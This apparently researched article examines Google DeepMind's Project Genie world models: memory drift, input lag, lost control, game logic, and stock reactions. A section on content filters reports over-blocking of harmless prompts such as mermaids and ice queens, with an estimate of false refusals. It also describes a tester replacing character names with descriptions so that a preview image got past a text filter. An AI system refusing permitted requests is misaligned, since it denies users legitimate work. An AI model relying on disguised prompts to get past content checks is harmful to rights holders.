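These steps simplify a calculation inside a neural network. Parker-Holder and Fruchter don't explain how the model finds the right earlier frame, but they do describe why the task is hard. The history grows as the session continues, and when a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to use information from a minute ago. At 24 frames a second, that information could be 1,440 frames back. The model has to repeat the calculation several times a second as new key presses arrive.

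DeepMind calls this consistency an "emergent capability". The website Human Progress quotes a 2025 report in which DeepMind says its researchers did not explicitly program the memory into the model. The ability presumably came from training on video. When a camera pans away from a house and back, the same house reappears, so a model will make better predictions if it uses the earlier frames.

This origin also makes faults hard to repair. No line of code in Genie 3 keeps the mug count at one, so a programmer can't correct the count by editing the code. DeepMind can train a better model or give it more of the history, but neither guarantees the right number of mugs.

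### Why small errors build up

Each frame feeds into the next, so if a road edge comes out slightly blurred, the next frame starts from a blurred edge. The model can correct some of this by referring to older, sharper frames, but it has no master copy of the road to check against.

This gradual change or loss of detail is called drift. It can happen to things that never leave the screen, so a tester may see it without turning around. In the world that Starling Lab made from a Dorothea Lange photograph, the textures softened after about half a minute. The racetrack may be another example, because the grass appeared late in the session, but Peters's description is too short to tell.

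Google lists one kind of drift as a known issue on the app's help page. It says that streams occasionally "get darker over time" and that it is working on the problem. The warning was still there in October 2026, nine months after the launch.

Google doesn't give a cause, but accumulating error could explain it. Random errors partly cancel out, because one frame may be a little too dark and the next a little too bright, but an error that always goes in the same direction keeps growing. If every frame were 0.05% darker than the one before, nobody would notice the change between frames, but after 1,440 frames the picture would have lost about half its brightness (0.9995^1440 ≈ 0.49).

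Missing paint is probably a different kind of failure from blurring or darkening. The streak could disappear while the rest of the snow looked as sharp as it did at the start, so fixing the blurring and darkening would not necessarily bring the paint back.

### How long does the memory last?

Earlier world models forgot much faster. In December 2024, software developer Simon Willison described Decart's Oasis, where a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground would look back to find a brand new world (Willison, 2024). A frame filled with sky shows almost nothing of the place below it, so a model that relies on its latest frames has little to rebuild from.

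DeepMind's own Genie 2 was better at this. Google DeepMind (2024) said it could remember parts of a world that had gone out of view and show them accurately when they came back. But *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations*, a news report from August 2025, says Genie 2's memory reached only about 10 seconds in most simulations, and compares this limit to a chatbot losing track of a long conversation.

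DeepMind's Parker-Holder and Fruchter also wrote that Genie 3's worlds stay "largely consistent for several minutes". This describes how long a world as a whole stays consistent, while the one-minute visual memory is how long something can stay out of sight and still reappear correctly. Their illustration shows a ruined Greek temple at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, and the trees to its left stay the same as they go in and out of view.

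DeepMind gave reporters a similar account before the announcement. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reported that Genie 3 could run for several minutes before visual faults appeared, while Genie 2 often failed well before 60 seconds.

Google later gave a much shorter figure than its earlier one of several minutes. According to TechSpot, the company said at the 2026 Game Developers Conference that Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for around a minute. TechSpot adds that the scene then quickly breaks down into "chaotic, hallucinated graphics". The two figures may reflect different standards, since a world can remain recognizable for minutes after its details start to go wrong.

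TechSpot also reports that, according to Google, the first release of Genie 3 managed only a few seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the 40-second temple recording from August 2025, or with Bellan's mostly successful checks in January. The remark may have been about an earlier Genie model.

The missing paint in Peters's test and the second mug in Bellan's both occurred in 60-second sessions, so they were failures even by the lower figure. The word "largely" allows for some mistakes, but DeepMind did not say how many to expect.

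### What a game engine does instead

A conventional game saves which parts of the ground are painted. The programmer might divide the ground into small tiles and record whether each one is painted. When the ball touches a tile, the game updates that tile's record. Whenever the tile comes into view, the engine checks the record and draws the right colour, even if the player has been away for an hour. A bug can still make a tile lose its paint, but a programmer can usually trace the fault to a particular instruction.

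This contrast led one Hacker News commenter, phailhaus, to call Google's approach a dead end. The commenter argued that a generated world would never be predictable enough to stay consistent, and that Google should instead train models to help write games, where ordinary code would make the world persist.

Another user, whalee, replied that people had once made the same argument about language models. Critics expected a long enough text to decay into nonsense because every new word adds another chance of error. Language models now write long, coherent texts, so accumulating error does not ruin the output of every system that works one step at a time.

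The reply is convincing about drift but less convincing about whether paint stays where the player put it. Most readers will forgive a long, coherent story that gets a minor character's eye colour wrong, but someone playing a game about covering the floor in paint needs every tile to be right. Better training could make errors rare, but saving the state of each tile would remove this source of error.

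### Does Genie 4 remember better?

In Genie 4, Google has supplemented the memory with models from its Gemini family. DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says their reasoning helps keep a simulation coherent. Popular AI reports that one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the next steps and checks whether they have happened. A second model could in principle detect an extra mug, but Google has not published figures on how many such errors it catches.

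DeepMind still lists consistency first among Genie 4's limitations. It says on its *Genie 4* page that visual details and object permanence (whether things continue to exist while out of view) "can shift or drift over time". This is more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex typed changes, or when the user moves around the scene. January's testers could not make typed changes, so they did not encounter that source of inconsistency.

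Hacker News users found possible examples of worlds changing in Google's launch footage, and Popular AI collected them. During a dragon flight, a second castle appears as the camera moves, although DeepMind's published prompt asks for one huge castle. In other cases, a castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist acquires a helmet. The clips were edited and the viewers did not control the camera, but anyone can replay the footage to check.

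The second castle looks like the same kind of mistake as the second mug and the second Link. Whoever wrote DeepMind's prompt for an underwater scene seems to have worried about duplicates too. The prompt specifies "exactly 2" axolotls, a kind of salamander, and later repeats that there should be no more.

Popular AI cautions that such errors don't prove Genie 4 lacks an internal representation of space. A neural network could hold a rough layout of the castle and still draw its tower badly. Google has not revealed enough about the model to settle this.

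Sessions have also become longer, mainly for the older model, Genie 3, whose worlds can now run for three minutes. overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) adds that a Genie 3 world can start from a 360-degree panorama. A panorama should help when the user first looks around, because it already shows what is behind the camera, but it can't help with paint the user adds later. In a three-minute session, a user can return to something last seen two minutes earlier, which is beyond the one-minute memory that DeepMind described in 2025.

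Google's figures for Genie 4 itself vary. DeepMind's page gives around a minute of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reported in October that the model could keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes.

Independent evidence is scarce. Tim Simmons, who makes videos as Theoretically Media, had early access in October and explored the model's consistency in a demonstration that Popular AI links to. Since Rivas and Kumar announced the wider release on 18 November, coverage has mostly repeated Google's description, and no reporter seems to have published a look-back test like Bellan's. Popular AI suggests testing consistency by putting an object behind a wall, walking away, returning to check that the same object is in the same place, and counting the failures over many runs.

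## How well could testers control what happened?

Peters and Bellan both found Genie 3's worlds hard to navigate. Peters experienced input lag throughout, and in some worlds he could turn the camera but not move his character. Bellan's key presses often did nothing or sent her the wrong way, so she zigzagged across a room to reach a doorway. Her characters also sometimes walked through walls.

### Was the lag just bad Wi-Fi?

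Peters's office has poor Wi-Fi, but moving closer to the router did not fix the lag. He wrote in The Verge that it was worse than the lag he sometimes gets with cloud gaming, where an ordinary video game runs on a company's server and the player receives the picture as a video stream. Project Genie also sends key presses and pictures over the internet, so a slow connection should slow both services. If Genie was slower, the extra delay probably came from Google's end.

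The comparison is rough because Peters was relying on his memory of other games and doesn't say whether he played them on the same Wi-Fi.

Parker-Holder explained what happens after a user presses a key in an interview for heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* at Google's developer conference in May 2026. The key press travels over the network to a cluster of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, where the model calculates the next frame and sends it back. He called doing this in real time "technically very demanding". Cloud gaming involves the same round trip, but the server runs a game engine instead of a large neural network.

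### How long might the delay be?

Google has not published a figure for Genie 3's delay. A world-model developer outside Google inferred on Hacker News that the model handles frames in groups of four. Google has not confirmed this, but it would explain a noticeable lag.

At 24 frames a second, four frames last about 167 milliseconds, while one frame of a game running at 60 frames a second lasts about 17 milliseconds. If the inference is right, Genie 3 can respond to a new key press only six times a second, compared with 60 for the game.

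If a user presses a key while the model is making a group, the key press can only affect the next group. The wait for that group to start is half a group on average, or about 83 milliseconds. The model then has to make the new group, which can take up to 167 milliseconds if it works on one group at a time and keeps up with the video. In the worst case, the user presses the key just after a group has started, and the two delays add up to about a third of a second.

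| | Length of one step | Average wait for the next step | Longest wait plus computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game at 60 frames a second | 17 ms | 8 ms | 33 ms |
| Genie 3, if it makes one frame at a time | 42 ms | 21 ms | 83 ms |
| Genie 3, if it makes four frames at a time | 167 ms | 83 ms | 333 ms |

None of these figures includes delays from the internet connection, keyboard or screen. The game's figures are also based on a simple program that finishes each frame before starting the next.

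The table includes the middle row because the developer may be wrong. heise online reports that Genie generates its worlds frame by frame, as DeepMind has said since 2025. If that is literally true, the model accounts for at most 83 milliseconds of the delay Peters felt, and the network or busy servers must have caused more of it. But "frame by frame" could be a simplification for a general audience. DeepMind has said that the model repeats its calculation several times a second, which could mean six times or 24.

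A high frame rate does not rule out a long delay between a key press and its effect on screen. Parker-Holder and Fruchter advertise real-time interaction at "a consistent 24 frames per second", which measures how often a new picture appears. Each picture could still be responding to a key the user pressed a third of a second earlier. Live television can likewise look smooth while running several seconds behind the match.

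### From a short delay to a zigzag

A delay of a third of a second makes steering difficult. Suppose the camera turns at 90 degrees a second and the picture runs 300 milliseconds behind the keys. A user turns towards a doorway and lets go of the key when the doorway reaches the middle of the screen. The camera keeps turning for another 300 milliseconds, or 27 degrees. From four metres away, an 80-centimetre doorway is only about 11 degrees wide, so the user ends up facing the wall beside it. Turning back the same way overshoots in the other direction.

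Neither reporter measured the turning speed or the delay, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show that lag alone could produce a walk like Bellan's. Lag could also make some keys seem to work backwards, because a user who switches from left to right will briefly see the end of the left turn and may think the right key caused it.

Lag is unlikely to explain everything Bellan saw, though. In the *WMEval* tests, control ranged from near-perfect to roughly backwards, depending on the scene. The quality of the connection presumably did not depend on the scene, so some of the steering errors probably came from the model.

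The dead keys are harder to explain. The app may check the keyboard only once for each group of frames. A quick tap could then start and finish between two checks and have no effect, while holding the key down would work. Google hasn't explained how the app reads the keys, so this is speculation.

### When only the camera moved

In some worlds, Peters could turn the camera with the arrow keys, but the keys for moving the character had no effect. This points to a fault in the model more clearly than the lag does, since the view could turn only if his key presses were reaching Google and new frames were coming back.

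Google lists this fault on its help page. It recommends making realistic scenes more game-like and uploading photographs that show the character prominently and near the centre.

Both tips make sense if the model has to infer from the picture what the keys should move. In a conventional game, a programmer connects the "forward" key to a particular character, but Genie 3 has no list of characters to connect it to. A large figure in the middle of the screen is an obvious candidate, but in a photograph of a busy street, the character could be any of the pedestrians or none of them.

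Google also warns that a character may run backwards, and recommends pressing the space bar to reset it. It doesn't explain why this works, but a plausible reason is that Genie 3 bases each new frame on earlier ones. Once a character has been running backwards for a second, the recent frames all show that motion, so the model is likely to continue it. A jump interrupts the pattern, and the character may land facing the right way.

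Running backwards could be intentional. In her tips for writing prompts, McHugh-Johnson lists it with flying and rolling on wheels as ways a user might ask a character to move. The prompt can therefore affect what the "forward" key does. This helps users who want to invent odd creatures, but it also means the same key may do different things in different worlds.

### Walking through walls

In a game engine, a wall blocks a character because a program checks whether the character is about to overlap it. If so, the program stops the character, however long the player holds down the key.

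Genie 3 runs no such check. To stop a character at a wall, the model has to predict a picture in which pressing "forward" doesn't bring the scene closer. It has learned that pressing "forward" usually does, and probably also that people don't pass through solid objects, so the two patterns conflict at the wall. If the model follows the first, the character goes through and the model has to generate a room on the other side.

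The training videos may not have helped much. They may have shown thousands of corridors but few people pushing against the end of one. People rarely walk into walls on camera, and players good enough to post videos of their games usually avoid it too.

Google's list of known issues doesn't mention walls, though it includes a general warning that worlds can't always follow real-world physics. Peters also complained of "sloppy" physics in his later column but gave no examples.

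### Why did Link open his paraglider?

Peters was surprised when the hero of his unlicensed Zelda world jumped and then opened a paraglider automatically. Harper points out that in the original game, the player has to press a button to open the paraglider.

In The Verge, Peters suggested that the model had learned the move from online videos of the game. Game recordings usually show the screen but not the player's hands, so a viewer sees Link jump off a cliff and the paraglider open, but not the button press in between. A model trained on enough of these clips will predict that a paraglider opens after a jump, because it usually does. In the original game, Link falls unless the player presses the button.

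Project Genie had no paraglider button to wait for, so the paraglider could open automatically or not at all.

Peters's explanation is an informed guess, but it fits how the model works and what Rivas told him about the training data. If his prompt mentioned a paraglider, that would also have made one more likely to open.

The incident shows that Genie 3 can supply actions the player never chose. This is often useful, since nine keys can't cover everything a character might do. The cardboard box in Google's sample prompt can shove things with its head only if the model triggers the move at the right moment. But the player can't refuse these actions. Somebody who wanted Link to drop straight into a lake would have had no key to keep the paraglider closed.

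The opposite happened in Rollerball when the ball stopped laying down paint and Peters had no key to start it again. In both worlds, part of what the character did depended on the model's prediction rather than on the player.

An unrequested paraglider is harmless in a one-minute game, but unrequested events would be a more serious fault in a simulator for training robots, which heise online describes as one of the team's main interests. For example, a simulated gripper might close around a cup without being told to, because in most videos a hand that reaches a cup then picks it up. A robot trained in that simulator could learn to reach for the cup without learning to close its gripper.

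### How DeepMind responded

Rivas and colleagues had already named poor control as a weakness in DeepMind's launch post, and Fruchter told Bellan that the team knew about the problems and hoped to give users more control.

In its launch post, Google says that lag and loss of control can happen "sometimes". Its help page describes the lag as "a known delay" between a key press and the action, and doesn't say that only some worlds are affected. This description is closer to what Peters experienced.

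Google says it is improving both, but gives no target or date. The two entries were still on the help page in October 2026. Google may have improved the product by then without updating the page, but there is no published measurement from January to compare with a later one.

### Can users control more in Genie 4?

Genie 4 adds a new kind of control by letting users type instructions while the world is running. According to DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, they can describe events, move the camera, add characters or change the weather.

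When an instruction involves several events in a row, Genie 4 uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to plan the steps. Gangwar reports that if the user then asks for something unplanned, Gemini changes the remaining steps. DeepMind uses a similar arrangement in its robotics experiments, where a larger Gemini model writes a plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the simulation runs.

By typing, a user could now ask for actions that have no key, such as opening the paraglider or keeping it closed. But typing is too slow for anything that depends on timing, so it suits starting a storm much better than steering through a doorway. At 40 words a minute, "open the paraglider" takes about four and a half seconds to type, and by then a falling character would usually have landed.

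They also leave more of the action to AI. The user chooses the goal, but Gemini plans the steps, and Genie 4 still has to predict how each one looks. One typed sentence may produce a chain of events, which suits someone directing a scene better than someone trying to play a character.

It is unclear whether the ordinary keys have become more responsive. Google advertises "real-time controls" to developers, and Rivas and Kumar promise subscribers real-time editing, but neither announcement gives a delay in milliseconds. DeepMind doesn't list lag among Genie 4's limitations, but this is weak evidence of an improvement, because its 2025 list for Genie 3 didn't mention lag either, and Peters later found a lot of it.

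No independent tester seems to have published a measurement of Genie 4's delay, but a subscriber could measure it with a phone. Many phones can film at 240 frames a second, or about four milliseconds a frame. The subscriber would film the keyboard and screen together, then count the frames between pressing a key and seeing the character move. Repeating the test with a cloud game on the same connection would give a rough idea of how much of the delay came from Genie.

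## What did it refuse to make?

Project Genie blocked Disney characters in both launch-week tests but let Peters make imitations of three Nintendo games. It also rejected Bellan's harmless requests for mermaids exploring an underwater fantasy land and for ice queens in wintry castles.

These refusals came from content filters, which can block a prompt, preview image or world for reasons such as copyright or nudity. Google has not explained how the filters worked in January, so the best evidence is what the two testers could and could not make.

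### Mario, then Kingdom Hearts

Peters doesn't give the prompts for his Super Mario 64, Metroid Prime and Zelda imitations, so it isn't clear whether he named Mario and Link or only described them.

Peters did publish his prompt for Kingdom Hearts, a series of games by the Japanese company Square Enix in which a boy called Sora travels with Disney characters. Project Genie refused it. Peters had asked for a steampunk world full of Disney characters and named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife, a character from Square Enix's Final Fantasy games. He described Sora without naming him, as a teenager with spiky brown hair and a blade like a key.

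Peters then replaced the names with descriptions. This time the app made a preview image with what he called in The Verge "dead ringers" for all five characters. But when he tried to generate the world itself, the app blocked him.

Shortly before he published, Project Genie also stopped making worlds based on Super Mario 64. It cited the "interests of third-party content providers".

| What the tester asked for | Preview image | World |
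|---|---|---|
| Super Mario 64, earlier in the week | Made | Made |
| Kingdom Hearts, with characters' names | Apparently blocked | Blocked |
| Kingdom Hearts, with descriptions only | Made | Blocked |
| Super Mario 64, just before publication | Not reported | Blocked |
| Mermaids or ice queens | Not reported | Blocked |

The Kingdom Hearts attempts suggest that Google checked requests at two or more stages. Peters got as far as a preview once he removed the names, so an early check probably looked at the words of the prompt. Another check then stopped him before Genie generated the world. It may have recognized the characters in the picture or applied stricter rules to the same text. Uploading a picture of Donald Duck with a prompt that said only "a bird in a garden" would help to show which, because a text filter would have no reason to block that prompt.

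The later check blocked the world but not the picture, so Peters could still see the five look-alikes, and The Verge published the image. The block came too late for a company that objects to copies of its characters.

It is also unclear what triggered the original refusal, since the prompt contained the word "Disney" as well as four characters' names. A prompt that named only Cloud Strife might have been accepted. Peters could have tested this by adding the names back one at a time.

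The change to Super Mario 64 shows that Google was adjusting the rules during the tests. Peters had asked the company why he could make worlds with Nintendo characters, and his question may have prompted the change, but he doesn't say which came first. He also doesn't say whether he tried Metroid and Zelda again. If they still worked, Google had blocked Super Mario 64 but not everything Nintendo owns.

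### Why block a mermaid?

Bellan ran into stricter filters than Peters, who had copied Nintendo games in the same week. Bellan couldn't make anything resembling nudity, or any world that "even remotely sniffed of Disney or other copyrighted material". She doesn't list the titles she tried, so she may not have asked for a Nintendo game, or she may have used the app after Google tightened the rules.

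Disney drew on two Hans Christian Andersen stories, "The Little Mermaid" (1837) and "The Snow Queen" (1844), for *The Little Mermaid* and *Frozen*. Both stories are long out of copyright. Copyright can protect Disney's own Ariel and Elsa, but other people can still create their own mermaids and ice queens.

A crude text filter might have treated "mermaid" or "ice queen" as a hint of a Disney film. Or a check on the generated picture might have blocked a real look-alike that Bellan never asked for. An image model trained on thousands of pictures of Elsa may produce someone very like her when a user asks for an ice queen in a castle. This is plausible, since Peters's descriptions led to recognizable characters without any names. Bellan doesn't say whether she saw a preview before the refusals, which would have helped to tell which explanation is right.

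The nudity filter could also have blocked the mermaids, since artists often paint them bare-chested, but that would not explain the ice queens. The app made Bellan's marshmallow castle, so castles and fantasy were not the problem in themselves.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block many harmless prompts. If 20 of every 1,000 prompts ask for a protected character, a filter that catches 95% of them but wrongly blocks 3% of the other 980 would block 19 prompts correctly and about 29 by mistake. About six in ten refusals would then hit harmless requests. These rates are hypothetical because Google has not published the real ones. Without a better filter, the only way to reduce the mistakes is to let through more requests for protected characters such as Elsa.

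On its help page, Google invites users who get blocked "in unexpected ways" to send feedback. It also says a world may fail because too many people are using the app, so a failure isn't always a refusal. The page mentions precautions to protect minors and uploaded photos of people, but nothing specific about copyright.

### Disney's letter

Google had a strong reason to be careful with Disney. In December 2025, less than two months before the launch, Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter over alleged copyright infringement on a "massive scale". TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reports that Disney complained about images and videos of characters from films including *Frozen* and *The Little Mermaid*, the two films closest to the worlds Bellan couldn't make.

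Disney also named Nano Banana, Google's family of image models, as one source of the copies. Nano Banana Pro makes Project Genie's previews, so Peters's picture of Donald and Goofy was the kind of output Disney had complained about.

Disney said it had been raising the matter with Google for months, and that Google had refused to use any technical measures against infringement although competitors had them. Disney demanded measures to prevent further infringing outputs. It also wanted Google to identify the Disney works used to train its models and stop using them.

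The threat was credible. TheWrap notes that Disney, alongside NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery, was already suing two other AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax. Disney was also taking a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and planned to license its characters to OpenAI's video app. Google's users would have been getting for free the characters that OpenAI had permission to offer.

This history probably explains much of the difference between Disney and Nintendo in the January tests. Google has not confirmed this, and the filters may have been in place before the letter. But Peters's results are consistent with Google mainly blocking characters whose owners had complained, and giving less protection to the rest.

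HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist* reports that Google replied to Disney the next day. Google removed the AI videos Disney had flagged and said it would keep talking to the company. It also defended its use of "public data from the open web" and pointed to two controls for copyright owners. Google-Extended lets website owners opt out of some AI training, and Content ID checks YouTube uploads for registered material.

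Neither control would do much about a Mario world. Nintendo can opt out its own website, but not the sites where players post recordings of its games. Content ID works best on uploads of existing films or songs, whereas Project Genie generates footage that resembles a game without copying any one recording.

### The argument over copying

The Nintendo worlds drew criticism within a day. In *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts*, Phillips (2026) complained of a "telling lack of restrictions around copyrighted material" and added that Google seemed to have trained the model on such material. Nintendo Life (2026) was blunter in its headline, *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool*.

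Kotaku went further and told readers that the imitations were illegal. Its main evidence was that Project Genie had blocked Super Mario 64, which it took as a sign that Google knew this too. The block doesn't show that, because the app also blocked mermaids, which are lawful to depict. A company may block lawful content to avoid a dispute. The critics may still be right about the Nintendo worlds, since the characters are easy to recognize and Nintendo had not licensed them, but no court has ruled on these worlds.

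Answering for Google, Rivas told The Verge that the prototype was "designed to follow prompts a user provides", and that the company was monitoring it closely and listening to feedback. This puts some of the responsibility on users, who do have to ask for something like a Mario world to get one, but it doesn't explain why the same app refused Kingdom Hearts. Google was already deciding which prompts to follow, and it blocked Super Mario 64 before Peters's article came out.

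Rivas described the training data as "primarily" publicly available material from the web. That description also leaves open whether the material's owners agreed to let Google train on it, and whether Google used other sources. Nintendo Life says that Google used billions of hours of YouTube videos, mostly without permission, but gives no source. Rivas's description doesn't confirm or rule out this claim. However, the paraglider that opened by itself in Peters's Zelda world suggests that recordings of the game were in the training data.

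Filters can therefore deal with only one of the critics' two complaints. Blocking a Mario world stops the app from showing a copy, but the model was still trained on whatever footage Google used. Disney had asked about both issues, and in the reply that HotHardware quotes, Google doesn't agree to identify the works it trained on.

### Takedowns, but no public lawsuit

ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that copyright holders were removing Genie footage from social media after the launch, though many clips were still online. Users had posted worlds with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog.

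ScreenHub's report is thin evidence of a crackdown, because it doesn't say which companies acted or how many clips they removed. It also says Project Genie had no specific guardrails against copyrighted material, which both first-hand tests contradict. Its mention of Shadow still suggests that gaps in the filters extended beyond Nintendo.

A new filter can't remove videos that people have already downloaded. The Verge later illustrated Peters's column about the app with a Project Genie image labelled "mario back". Copyright owners who want old clips removed have to pursue them wherever people have posted them. For material inside the app, Google's help page directs them to a legal complaint form, where they must choose "Other" from a list of Google products.

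Nintendo does not seem to have commented publicly on Project Genie by early December 2026, and no lawsuit or licence covering its characters in the app seems to have become public. Nintendo Life speculated on 30 January that the company's lawyers might already be in touch with Google. Nintendo's silence doesn't mean it was content, since the two companies could have talked privately and blocking Super Mario 64 may have removed the most obvious cause for complaint. HotHardware thought in December 2025 that a larger lawsuit by Disney was on hold.

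### Typed changes make filtering harder

Genie 4 gives Google more to check because users can type changes during a session. In January, Google could check the prompt and the preview, then let the session run. With Genie 4, a user could start with an empty street, which no filter should block, and then try to add Mario by typing "a moustached plumber in a red cap".

To catch this, Google would have to check each typed instruction, the frames that follow it, or both. It could save work by checking only a sample of the frames. Gemini 3.8 Flash already monitors the scene to keep planned events on track, so it might also be able to detect protected characters, though Google has not said that it does.

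Genie 4's ability to generate spoken dialogue adds another difficulty, because a character could look original and still have a famous actor's voice. Companies can treat the rights to characters and performers separately. Disney's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covered the characters but not the performers who play or voice them.

Gangwar reports that Google marks everything Genie 4 generates with SynthID, an invisible watermark. The watermark can help show that a clip came from Google's AI, but it doesn't prevent the clip from depicting characters like Mario.

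No tester seems to have published a repeat of the Kingdom Hearts or mermaid prompts with Genie 4, so it is unknown whether Google has closed the gaps or stopped blocking harmless ideas.

Parker (2026) reports in *Claude Can No Longer Produce A 'Recreation' Of Existing Games* that Anthropic tried a broader rule in October 2026, when it stopped its Claude models from recreating a specific existing game "even if it is renamed or called original". A similar rule in Project Genie would cover Peters's second Kingdom Hearts prompt, which removed only the names. Enforcing it would require a filter that can distinguish a disguised Elsa from an ordinary ice queen, which Google's filters failed to do in January.

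## How did it compare with video games?

In his February column, Peters wrote that the Nintendo imitations he made with Project Genie weren't "even in the same universe of quality" as the real games. He also argued that AI may never match the best games people make. His tests support the first judgment well, but one-minute sessions can't show whether AI will ever match those games.

### A minute with nothing to do

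In Rollerball, Peters could roll around and leave paint, but he had no goal to achieve. His Mario, Metroid and Zelda worlds had no goals either, and no scores or sound, so he could only walk and jump. When the minute ended, he could download a recording, but he couldn't export the world to a game engine to develop it further.

He had a little more fun in Backyard Racetrack because it gave him a road to follow. He drove badly, partly because of the input lag, but wrote in The Verge that he enjoyed trying to make the turns until part of the road turned to grass. The app gave him no lap time or opponent, but staying on the road was a goal, and he could always see whether he was meeting it. Other users could try the same thing by asking for a place with an obvious route, such as a ski run.

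Peters had the most fun making the Nintendo look-alikes, which made him laugh. He called them "basically unplayable", so the fun probably came from seeing what the app would produce. He couldn't imagine people wanting to spend long in such worlds any time soon.

He also conceded that his standards might be too high for an experimental prototype. Fruchter had told him that Google did not yet see Project Genie as a finished product for everyday use. A prototype that makes a world from a short prompt should not have to compete with a game that took a large team years to make. But investors were asking that week whether software like this could replace games, and the comparison helps answer that question.

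### The key and the locked door

A game needs much more than a world to look at. Suppose the player has to find a key to open a door. In an ordinary game, it works roughly like this:

1. The game stores the fact that the player has no key.
2. When the player touches the key, the program removes it from the floor and updates the stored fact.
3. When the player tries the door, the program checks that fact and opens the door only if the player has the key.
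4. If the player saves and quits, the game keeps the fact for the next session.

The stored facts are the game's state, and the check at the door is one of its rules. The locked door also gives the player an objective. These are useful only if the game responds reliably, because a player who finds that the key works only sometimes has no reason to look for it.

Genie 3 has no such store of facts. Once the key is in the character's pocket, it may not appear in any new frame. When the character reaches the door, the model has to predict whether it opens, and both outcomes look equally natural. To predict correctly, the model would have to connect the door with a frame from perhaps 40 seconds earlier, when the character picked up the key.

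Longer tasks are harder because each step is another chance to fail. If the model got each step right 90% of the time, to take a hypothetical figure, it would complete a five-step task in about 59% of attempts and a 20-step task in about 12%. This is why a model can look impressive for a few seconds and still be unable to run a simple quest.

Tejas Kulkarni, an AI researcher, found this weakness in August 2025, when DeepMind invited him to try Genie 3 before the app existed. After a day with it, he reported that it failed at simple game logic, such as collecting keys or points and then unlocking a door, and at one-on-one combat games. He also found that it made obvious mistakes with towers of blocks, a classic psychology test of intuitive physics, and that the range of actions was limited.

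Kulkarni's list is older than the January tests and describes a research preview, so DeepMind may have fixed some of these faults before the launch. Project Genie still seems to have had trouble with falling objects, though, because it usually failed the toppling test in *WMEval*.

Combat involves several of these problems at once. The opponent has to act independently, and the system has to register whether each blow lands and keep track of the damage. DeepMind still lists interactions between independent characters among Genie 4's limitations.

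Kulkarni found the system mind-blowing when it worked, and expected this kind of AI to disrupt the games industry within five years. DeepMind's *Genie 4* page now names a Tejas Kulkarni among the model's core contributors. The failures he listed are more convincing than his forecast, because an enthusiast had little reason to exaggerate them.

### Does a game have to be predictable?

Jonathan Lai, a general partner at a16z, thinks world models are poorly suited to traditional games because nobody knows exactly what they will generate next. mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets* quotes Lai as saying that today's games are "fundamentally deterministic", meaning the same actions in the same situation produce the same result.

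That goes a little too far, since many games rely on chance. Card players shuffle the deck, and Peters opens his column with *Rogue* (1980) and *Minecraft*, which generate new worlds. But the developers of those games decide what chance can change. *Minecraft* can put a mountain almost anywhere, while the rules for digging through it stay the same. In Genie 3, chance also affects whether a wall is solid.

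Players improve by trying again under the same rules. Someone who takes a corner too fast can brake earlier on the next lap, but only if the corner is still there. Project Genie regenerates a world on each visit, so Peters could not have practised his racing lines even with perfect controls, and two friends could not fairly compare their times on the track.

### What others saw in it

Harper was much more positive than Peters and called Project Genie "an impressive technical achievement". He wrote that it could make playable imitations of big-budget games such as *Elden Ring*, though he acknowledged that the gameplay was limited. Their verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Harper was mainly comparing the app with earlier AI imitations of games, while Peters was comparing it with the games themselves.

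Sweeney, whose company makes Unreal Engine, also took the technology seriously. He predicted that AI built around game engines and AI built around world models would keep overtaking each other "until they come together for maximum effect". He complained that world models have too little memory and store it inefficiently. In his ideal combination, the AI supplies broad knowledge of how things look and sound, and the engine keeps the data that must stay the same.

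In the locked door example, a world model would draw the room and an engine would record who has the key. This arrangement would suit Epic, which could still license its engine, but it would also fix the fault that Kulkarni found.

DeepMind says it isn't trying to replace games. Alexandre Moufarek, its product lead for Project Genie, discussed the project's purpose at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026. TechSpot's *Google improves Project Genie world consistency* reports his view that nobody could yet simply make a game with Genie 3. He hoped developers would experiment with it, and Wccftech's *Google says Project Genie not built for making video games* (2026) reports that he talked about new kinds of game that people couldn't imagine without AI.

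The main goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe Genie 3 as a way to train AI agents in an unlimited supply of simulated environments. DeepMind also wants to use these worlds for robots.

Some of Peters's complaints matter less for that purpose. An agent doesn't need a score on the screen, because a researcher can tell it to find a red door and use a separate program to judge whether it succeeded. A different world each time can even help, since the agent can't memorize the level. Unreliable physics and controls would still be a problem.

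### Game companies' shares fell anyway

Investors reacted as if Project Genie were a serious rival to games. The Verge's *Video game company stock prices dip* gives these closing prices for 30 January, the day after the launch:

| Company | Business | Closing price | Change in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-Two | Publishes *Grand Theft Auto* | $220.30 | −7.9% |
| Roblox | Runs a platform for games made by its users | $65.76 | −13.2% |
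| Unity | Makes a game engine | $29.10 | −24.2% |

Other reports give different figures because they used prices from earlier in the day. For example, Reuters' *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model* (2026) reported Take-Two down 10% and Unity down 21% that afternoon. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped following Google’s Project Genie* says Unity fell by 35% at one point, but the prices in the same article, $38.40 and $27.80, show a fall of about 28%.

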